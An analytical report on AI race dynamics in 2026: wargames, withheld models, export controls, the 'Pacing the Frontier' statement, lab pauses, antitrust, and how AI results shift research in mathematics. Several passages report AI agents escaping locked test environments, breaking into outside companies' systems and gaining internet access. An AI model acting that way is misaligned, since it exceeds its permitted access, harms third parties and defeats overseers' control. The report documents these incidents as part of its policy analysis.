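When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. In quite a few games, the side that was behind learned from published research or spying that its rival was close to radically transformative AI, a level that includes AGI, and attacked to stop it. The formal models leave out this response because teams can only adjust their own speed and safety. Governments mostly reacted to problems that earlier systems had caused. A measure of global stability that started at 7 out of 10 typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

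In almost every game, facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy such an AI the chance to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many players knew the field well and had spent the game talking about safety. Some games included an agreed pause at an earlier stage, and those tended to end better.

These results are more useful as a list of things that could happen than as evidence of how likely they are. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged what happened in it and wrote the paper. They filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies would outrun governments that did not act early, so the finding about slow governments is partly a result of the rules. Technology advanced faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, and players knew that the game would soon end, so waiting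 may have seemed pointless.

The players came mainly from Europe and North America, and at least 39 games included people who worked on AI or were training to. Those who played China's leaders tended to portray them as careful about safety and quite consistent, which shows how such people imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also did not compare similar groups with and without a public demonstration, so the games, like the online race experiment, cannot measure a demonstration's effect.

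## Whether restraint is possible after a demonstration

The race argument's last step is that attempts at restraint fail once a demonstration shows what AI can do. In 2026, AI companies and the United States government held back powerful models several times. Mostly they limited who could use a model and left its developer free to build the next one. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training, each time after losing control of its own models.

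### The argument that bans fail

Goertzel and Pitt expected any ban on AGI research to fail after a Sputnik moment, because by then everyone would see the benefits. Some states might ban the technology out of fear, but others would carry on. Governments struggle to agree on and enforce treaties even against plain dangers such as nuclear weapons and pollution, and AGI would advance quickly while they negotiated. The states still developing it would gain a growing advantage, which would give them more reason to stay out of a treaty.

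Cheating on a ban would also be easy. Other countries can detect a nuclear test from far away, but a secret AI programme gives off no such signal. A failed ban could be worse than none, because careful countries would obey it while "rogue nations" kept working. AGI would then arrive somewhat later, from developers who cared less about ethics.

Goertzel and Pitt allowed one exception. If severe technical bottlenecks slowed progress from the demonstration to AGI, governments might have time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons, which have only partly worked.

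The two could think of few historical cases in which an advanced economy had slowed a technology that was hard to define, useful in many industries and dangerous only in theory. Governments had slowed nuclear power, but that was a single, clearly defined industry with modest benefits and immediate risks.

This argument is about bans on research and may not apply to milder measures. A company can delay a release or let inspectors in without waiting for a treaty. Banned research may also be easier to detect than it seemed in 2012, when Goertzel and Pitt imagined a hedge-fund programmer quietly adding better machine-learning code to a trading system. Companies now train the leading models on many specialised chips in large data centres, which are much harder to hide. Goertzel and Pitt's historical claim covers only speculative dangers, so it applies less to a technology that has already done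 damage.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

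Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have similar models and that some would be less careful, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing it gave Mythos to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. It also planned to develop better safeguards, try them on a less dangerous model and eventually release models as capable as Mythos.

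Like the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, Mythos was a demonstration that rivals could not examine. Some partners had been using it for several weeks before the announcement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden period like this makes pacing harder to sustain.

Chinese commentators mostly believed the announcement. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect. The technology outlet GeekPark published a defence of the decision, arguing that people would prepare for the threat only if Anthropic disclosed it, but that releasing the model could set off a catastrophe.

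IDC, a consulting firm, had analysts in China who were more worried about the country's exclusion. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software as Western ones, but Glasswing's members would hear about its flaws and repair them first. Chinese security companies would have to develop the technology on their own. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, added that if leading models stayed private, trailing companies could no longer train their models on the leaders' outputs.

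Withholding a model can therefore hold back rivals more than its developer, and a government whose developers are held back might respond by hurrying. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that the new capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. However, the reactions ChinaTalk collected come from journalists, consultants and security specialists, and do not show that any Chinese laboratory changed its plans.

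Some people thought the withholding was marketing. Founder Park imagined Anthropic selling protection to companies that shared its values, and remarked that "collecting protection money makes money too". The influencer account Cyber Zen Heart accepted that the safety concern was genuine but thought Anthropic was also testing its pricing power. Mythos would cost five times as much as Anthropic's previous best model after the free credits ran out. One of ChinaTalk's readers thought Anthropic was peddling fear before selling shares to the public.

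Anthropic did gain publicity and was heading for a stock market listing. But the capability was real, since the maintainers of the affected software had already patched the flaws Anthropic described. The company also temporarily gave up the income from selling its best model to everyone. A sincere company or a cynical one might have done this, so its motive can't be inferred from the decision. The motive matters less to the race argument than the length of the delay, which was about two months.

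### The American export controls

ForkLog (2026) reported that Anthropic released Fable 5 to all its users in June. Fable 5 had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to approved users, but it had more safeguards.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because the order covered foreigners living in the United States and would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again.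 It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days.

In return, Anthropic offered to give federal testers its most advanced models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how badly a user had broken through a model's safeguards. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported. OpenAI delayed the full release and divided access into tiers.

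The episode is evidence that governments can act even after a capability becomes valuable. The US government took two of the world's most powerful models off the market without a treaty. But Anthropic could keep training their successors, and an order aimed at foreigners serves competition as well as safety, since it keeps a useful tool away from rival states.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew both lessons from Mythos. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it was time to move beyond transparency to binding rules. He had thought such rules premature in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. He proposed that independent testers check the largest models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a dangerous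 model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

In the same essay, Amodei argued that democracies should share AI chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. He compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A reader who accepted the whole essay would want both more caution from American companies and a longer American lead.

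### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 4 June Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and called for a way to pause AI development worldwide. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes Anthropic as the first leading laboratory to make that call explicitly. The company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers did the same and outsiders could verify it, according to a passage quoted by the legal site Lawfare.

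In a related statement on 28 July, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but they wrote that society might need to buy time and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

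*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), includes a copy of the list of signatories from the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The list soon passed 1,200. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

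Most employees did not sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was missing. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff.

Those who did sign wanted different things, according to comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the laboratories would design the tools themselves before the government stepped in.

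By contrast, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft. He objected that the text opened by calling a better future "not guaranteed" when experts were arguing over the chance that AI would destroy civilisation. thezvi replied that the wording was deliberately vague and had attracted signatures that a blunter text would have lost.

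That compromise limits what the statement proves. Signing it did not commit any company to delaying a release or shrinking a training run. The signatures do show that many people inside the laboratories believed competition was preventing them from slowing down and wanted a way for everyone to slow down together. Goertzel and Pitt had thought such an arrangement would be impossible to monitor.

### GPT-6 Astra and Amodei's proposal

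Five weeks later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its leaders described the release as the arrival of AGI, which others dispute. The next day the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter urging laboratories to agree on a shared pace that third parties could verify. The signatories expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

A few days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite view, saying that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else matters", Axios reported. Goertzel and Pitt predicted much the same reaction from governments to a proposed ban. Meanwhile Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

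On 12 September Amodei made his own proposal. Since about the summer, wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, AI had been advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by an incident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which its AI agents broke out of a test and into other companies' systems. In his view a more capable group of agents, equally badly aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He set out three steps:

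1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company is following its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

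Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Admitting evaluators partly addresses Goertzel and Pitt's point about detection, since it makes a company much easier to monitor, but a state running a secret programme would presumably refuse them.

Amodei also said he had not wanted to slow down in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By 2026 the models were good enough to study, and he thought one or two more years of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. On this view, a demonstration of capability makes restraint more useful as well as more difficult.

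Rivals responded quickly to the call for slower AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right" (The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind liked the direction but thought the details needed work. Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

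If Musk is right, the public would see slower progress while the laboratories carried on as before. Users would be safer from misuse, but the gap between public and private models would widen, and rivals would find it harder to tell whether anyone was slowing development.

Investors and President Trump were less enthusiastic about a slowdown. Axios had reported in the summer that about 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI. According to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*, AI shares fell on the Monday after Amodei's essay, and Trump said that a slowdown was unnecessary and would endanger the American lead over China. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping.

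By November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws requiring audits and setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the evaluators but found that no laboratory had given them the full access it had promised, because the companies also wanted to protect their trade secrets.

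### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI went further than the other companies in one respect, by pausing part of its own development. The first pause followed the incident that worried Amodei. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

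The second pause was shorter but broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reported that it had since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a central system that could halt a model's output within 35 seconds. It also introduced reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before public release.

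These pauses are the clearest evidence in 2026 that a leading company can stop work in the middle of a race. No law required them, and there is no sign that OpenAI waited for its rivals to stop too. But OpenAI paused to repair its own containment and resumed once it had done so. A company that accepts a two-week delay to fix a fault may still refuse a six-month delay to let safety research catch up.

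OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses and announced its Millennium Prize proof within a week of the release. The first pause did not stop the company from giving two of the year's most striking demonstrations soon afterwards.

### The White House Accord and talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of commitments. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists four measures that each agreed to adopt:

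- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent board committee that receives reports and has problems fixed

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. The text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law. None of the four measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

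The administration did follow up. In December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), with minimum standards for the internal controls due by 31 January. The Accord provides for supervision but does not itself limit how fast the companies develop AI, although an auditor might find a danger that persuades a company to wait.

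Talks with China have produced less. In September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for the two governments to report AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline can keep an accident from looking like an attack, but it does not restrict what either side builds. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not sign their first agreement limiting long-range missiles until 1972. If AI diplomacy takes as long, Goertzel and Pitt will have been right about treaties.

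American supporters of pacing also ask a lot of China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants tighter restrictions on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, so that a slowdown does not let China overtake the United States. These restrictions might make it safer for American companies to slow down. But Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that an agreement was meant to preserve their disadvantage, and would then have little reason to accept inspectors.

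### The antitrust suit

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to improve products more slowly could look like one. Eight days after Amodei's essay, Stan (2026) reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI.

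The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's written statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one. A company that wants its rivals to trust its restraint has to announce it, but a plaintiff can present such announcements as evidence of a secret deal.

An antitrust waiver would help, but lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have objected that it could strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that Europe has no authority that companies could ask for a waiver. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about the law discourages laboratories from working together on safety, whether or not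 their fears of being sued are justified.

The law threatens joint agreements that would make slowing down less of a disadvantage for each company, but it does not stop a company from slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with its pauses. A government could remove most of the difficulty by ordering all companies to meet the same standard, which is one practical advantage of the legislation Amodei proposed in November.

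### What triggered each act

A demonstration of capability and a warning shot can both lead to restraint, but in 2026 they tended to lead to different kinds.

| Date in 2026 | Act | Likely trigger | What it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | Capability | General release, for about two months |
| 12 June | US restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Capability, and fear of misuse | Access, for 18 days |
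| June | US asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | Capability | Full release |
| July and August | OpenAI's first pause | Loss of control and harm to other companies | Some training |
| 28 July | Pacing the Frontier | Capability in the text, with a recent breach in the background | Nothing yet |
| 12 September | Amodei's proposal | Both | Nothing directly |
| 20 September | OpenAI's second pause | Loss of control | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days |
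| 29 September | White House Accord | Probably several earlier incidents | Nothing directly |

Some of these cases are hard to classify. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos because of the model's skill at finding security flaws, but according to ChinaTalk, Mythos had also escaped a restricted environment during testing. Pacing the Frontier discussed automated research and did not mention the breach that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier. Its organisers had probably begun before the disclosure, since they would have needed time to agree on wording with employees of rival companies. The breach may still have persuaded more people to sign.

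When capability was the main reason for restraint, companies and officials restricted access. Only a loss of control led a company to stop training. This makes some sense, because officials were worried about misuse of Mythos and Fable, and keeping a model away from the wrong users reduces that danger without ending the research. Restricting customers does not help when a model escapes during testing, since no customer is involved.

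Both pauses happened at one company within about two months, so the sample is small. A loss of control also does not always lead to a pause. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents, and he responded by proposing evaluators and pacing, which he distinguished from halting training. But the pattern suggests a gap in Goertzel and Pitt's argument. They considered what would happen after an achievement that made AGI look attractive and close, but not after one that came with an accident, which gives the developer its own reason to stop.

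### Whether development slowed

OpenAI's announced pauses add up to about 25 days. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, a company that stopped all progress for 25 days would have models with time horizons about 15% shorter than without the pause. OpenAI probably lost less, because the first pause covered only some training and its staff could continue other research during both pauses.

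Companies kept releasing new models. By 6 October Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to approved security specialists through a programme with three levels of access, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November. Goertzel and Pitt's exception did not apply either, since nobody reported a technical bottleneck after the summer's demonstrations and Amodei's main complaint was that progress had sped up. A speed limit like the one he proposed would create a delay deliberately, but governments would have to agree on it while the technology was still advancing quickly.

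The September promises may have had some effect that is not visible in model releases. A model released in November may have finished most of its training before Amodei wrote his essay, and companies might have moved even faster without the year's warnings. To find out, evaluators would need to know how much computing power each company had planned, before September, to use for training and how much it used afterwards.

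## Effects on what researchers choose to study

A demonstration can change what researchers work on as well as how fast they work, because scientists and their funders notice which methods succeed. Since ChatGPT appeared, many computer scientists have moved into research on language models. In 2026, leading mathematicians complained that AI companies were treating mathematics as a testing ground. Such shifts are fairly easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they are excessive.

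### A test for distortion

A demonstration warrants a shift of effort if it is good evidence that a line of work is productive, but the shift becomes a distortion when prestige, funding or fear moves researchers further than the evidence justifies. Suppose a funder divides its money equally between two methods it considers equally promising, and one of them then solves a problem nobody had been able to solve. Moving to a 70–30 split may well be warranted. To drop the second method altogether, the funder would need evidence that this method has little left to offer, which the first method's success does not provide.

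According to LessWrong, Goertzel hoped research would shift from brain simulation, which tries to reproduce a brain's workings in software, to computer-science approaches. Goertzel (2007) had already called the choice of approach the big question for people interested in general intelligence. By 2010 he also had a stake in the answer, because his OpenCog project took a computer-science approach.

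A successful OpenCog demonstration would have been strong evidence for OpenCog's design and weaker evidence for other computer-science designs. It would have been hardly any evidence against brain simulation, which might only have needed more time. Some brain simulation also has other aims, and a funder who wants to understand epilepsy has no reason to stop paying for a model of the cortex because a program can hold a conversation. The striking demonstrations actually came from large neural networks trained on text, which are very different from OpenCog. Anyone who responded by backing computer-science approaches in general would have funded many designs that the demonstrations gave no reason to trust.

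Too many researchers can also choose the same method, even when each has a good reason to. If one method looks slightly better than another, each of a thousand researchers may be right to work on it. But the thousandth adds little to what the others are doing, and nobody is left to test the other method.

### Language research after ChatGPT

*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar, Peng and colleagues, 2023) provides the best count of researchers who moved into the field after ChatGPT. It uses 16,979 papers on large language models from a public archive to compare 2023 with 2018 to 2022. Half of the first authors in 2023 were newcomers from parts of computer science other than language processing. Research topics also broadened, with language-model papers in the archive's section on computers and society increasing 20-fold.

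The timing is consistent with an effect from ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month before the second period began. But in February 2023 Meta began giving researchers copies of its LLaMA models, which let them run experiments that had previously needed a company's help. A computer scientist who switched that spring might have been responding to the publicity, the new tools or both.

Because the study covers only papers about language models, it shows which researchers entered the field but not what work they gave up. A vision researcher who drops a failing project to study chatbots has lost little, while one who abandons a promising project because reviewers and employers now want chatbots is a clear case of distortion. Each would appear in the data as one new author. To distinguish the two cases, someone would have to trace the newcomers' earlier projects and check whether anybody else took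 them up.

### Whether AI narrows the range of questions

Well before ChatGPT, some researchers worried that AI research was narrowing. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) extracted topics from the text of AI papers and measured how widely the papers were spread across those topics. They found that diversity had stagnated in the years before their study. Research involving private companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

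Deep learning had produced several famous demonstrations by then, including AlphaGo, and any of them might have drawn people in. But the method also worked and kept improving for years afterwards, so much of the shift toward it was probably warranted. The finding about companies is better evidence of distortion, because a company has a commercial reason to prefer methods that only rich organisations can afford.

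*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences and uses a language model to identify those whose research used AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics studied was 4.63% smaller with AI, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less.

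One would expect this pattern if adopting AI is good for each scientist but less good for science. AI works best where there is plenty of data, so scientists who adopt it tend to concentrate on questions that already have data. But Hao and colleagues measured the effects of using AI as a tool, which began decades before the recent demonstrations. Scientists who adopt AI may also be more ambitious or better funded than the rest, so the tool probably doesn't account for their whole career advantage. A 4.63% contraction is also small enough that faster progress on the remaining topics could make up for it.

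None of the three studies isolates the effect of a demonstration. A better design would compare two fields that had been changing in similar ways before a demonstration relevant to only one of them. It would also need some measure of whether the new work was worth doing, since even a large and sudden shift can be warranted.

### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

A demonstration may also affect the goals that a whole field sets itself. The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that recent advances in language models have renewed interest in human-level intelligence as the single aim of the field, and that this aim makes it harder to choose good research goals. It describes six traps:

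- People who use the same word believe that they agree on what they are trying to build.
- A vague goal encourages bad science, because researchers cannot design a clear test of whether they have made progress.
- Choices about which abilities matter look purely technical, although they depend on values.
- A goal can win support through money, fashion or luck rather than merit.
- The promise of generality lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and how well it must work.
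- People outside the field, including those whom the systems will affect, have little part in choosing the goals.

The fourth trap closely resembles the test for distortion. If a laboratory can raise ten times as much for "AGI" as for better hearing aids, its scientists may switch to AGI without learning anything about which project is more likely to succeed. The paper recommends specific scientific, engineering and social goals, and suggests supporting and benefiting human beings if the field needs one unifying goal.

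Defenders of AGI as a goal can reply that a shared aim concentrates effort usefully. Researchers who want general systems have a reason to share methods and to notice when a discovery in one area works in another. Specialised research also has a record of losing to general methods. The mathematician Timothy Gowers runs a group in Cambridge that studies how people prove theorems so that computers can do the same. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), Gowers concedes that language models can now clearly prove interesting theorems without insights into how people do it, and that one of the main motivations for his group's work has disappeared.

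This is good evidence for general methods, but a weaker argument for making AGI the goal. A hospital can use a general model to read scans, and specify the error rate it will accept, without wanting a machine that matches people at everything. The alternative goal of benefiting human beings would not help a funder choose between two projects, because almost any project could claim to meet it. The paper's stronger proposal is to have many specific goals, which would let some researchers pursue general intelligence without requiring the rest to describe their work as a step toward it.

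### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it in parallel for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Earlier that day, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had published AI-assisted results on similar equations. Buckmaster said OpenAI took up the problem only after hearing about their research, then copied an unusual approach that had taken the pair months to develop. OpenAI denied seeing any of their work.

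Three days later Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems, but said companies were harming mathematics by using those problems as a benchmark, or standard test of ability.

The medallists see famous problems as a measure of how well people understand a subject. Until recently, anyone who solved one had almost certainly found a new idea, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified over many years until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also set problems to train students. If a company rushes out an answer with little explanation and without proper credit for earlier work, mathematicians gain the answer but may lose the understanding and training that come from working on the problem.

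Gowers, also a Fields medallist, did not sign, but he gives an example of what the signatories fear losing. When he was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with cubes. The first five are 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The gaps between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are both 6. He found that taking gaps repeatedly ends in a constant for any power. This got him no closer to a proof, but when his teachers later reached the topic, he understood it much better than he otherwise would have.

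The declaration warns that mass-produced answers "could destroy fertile ground", but it does not measure whether mathematicians have changed what they study. The evidence so far is anecdotal. In July Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He said he was trying to direct as many people as he could into AI safety, according to Understanding AI's article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. But many of the more than 20 mathematicians interviewed for that article were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future, and several had found AI useful in limited ways.

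Famous open problems appeal to AI companies as demonstrations because the public has heard of them and a model cannot have memorised the answers. In June, Peter Woit of Columbia University suggested a financial motive as well. He argued in *End of Civilization News* that hundreds of billions of dollars depended on how investors compared OpenAI with Anthropic, and that this explained much of why the companies spent so much on obscure conjectures and then publicised the results. Woit was describing an incentive and had no evidence from inside either company, and he admitted that he knew little about the systems' capabilities.

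By that month many mathematicians were already worried about the publicity. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called for action on the use of AI in research. In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026) explained that he had helped write the declaration partly because company publicity was distorting people's image of what mathematics is for. If students and funders get their view of mathematics from these announcements, the demonstrations could influence which research gets support even if mathematicians ignore them.

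### Replies to the medallists

The main reply is that the results are real knowledge. *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*, an Economist article republished by Hindustan Times, argues that humanity is hardly worse off for knowing more. Daniel Litt, whose views Monitor.hr summarises in *Samo da se ne preračuna*, says mathematicians should be delighted if a machine can solve a problem for the price of a good dinner. He thinks it matters less who or what found a proof than whether people understand it.

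In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, concludes that building on machine proofs, once a computer has checked them, adds to what mathematicians can do. Mathematicians already routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. Nguyen also considers it a discovery if a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine.

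A proof published in November supports both sides. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about a function closely tied to prime numbers. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that the computer-checked version is 17 million lines long. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Many theorems that number theorists had proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold without that assumption, whether or not anyone understands the proof. But a mathematician who wants to use the proof's method on a different function must first find that method among the millions of lines. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University complained that the proof does not answer the question "why?" at all.

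A second reply is that mathematicians had already distorted their own field. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed in the same pair of responses that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers. He found it strange to build a system that rewards this and then blame machines for being good at it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, likewise argues that the economics of the field rested on mistaking finished results for the real work long before anyone trained a model. If they are right, AI has worsened an existing distortion.

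Gowers disputes the standard the medallists judge by. Some mathematicians seek understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to gain understanding. He thinks having people all along this range has been good for mathematics, and he does not want to tell many of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong.

His point matters for the test because whether a line of work is worthwhile depends on what one wants from it. Suppose a number theorist gives up a famous problem because an AI company will probably solve it first. If she only wanted the answer, her decision is warranted. If the attempt would have trained three students and produced a useful new theory, her decision may be a distortion caused by the fear of coming second. The replies show that AI results have value, but not how many mathematicians are in her position.

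### The new rules at STOC

Theoretical computer scientists have responded by changing how they judge papers. *Explaining the New Policies*, written for the 2027 edition of STOC, a leading conference in the field, says that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important open problem without understanding the problem or why it matters. The organisers fear a flood of submissions, a fall in quality, and talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions about their own work.

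They had some reason to expect a flood:

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Latest submissions |
|---|---|---|
| STOC | About 800 in both 2025 and 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 |
| SODA (algorithms) | 2026 edition | 50% more for 2027 |
| ITCS (theory) | 2026 edition | 66% more for 2027 |
| ICLR (machine learning) | 12,000 for 2025 and 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 |

The organisers had thought 1,200 to 1,600 papers was a reasonable forecast for 2027. STOC's total exceeded that even though each author could appear on no more than five papers, and it might have been higher without the limit.

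STOC submissions are now public and carry their authors' names, and every listed author must be human. Authors may use AI if they disclose it. They must record a 20- to 30-minute talk that explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how the work relates to earlier research. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

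This nearly makes the medallists' standard a condition of publication. Someone with a modest theorem and a clear idea should do better than someone who asked a model to settle a well-known conjecture and cannot follow the result. That could draw people back toward problems they understand. But authors may use AI to prepare their slides, and a well-coached speaker can probably give a passable half-hour talk on a proof they only partly follow. The organisers describe the rules as experiments.

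The figures measure how many papers people submit, not what they study, and submissions could double while the mix of topics stayed the same. Someone could check the topics for 2027 in STOC's public list of submissions, but the conference did not publish its submissions in earlier years. Comparing the 2027 list with the papers accepted in those years would not separate changes in what people study from the preferences of past reviewers.

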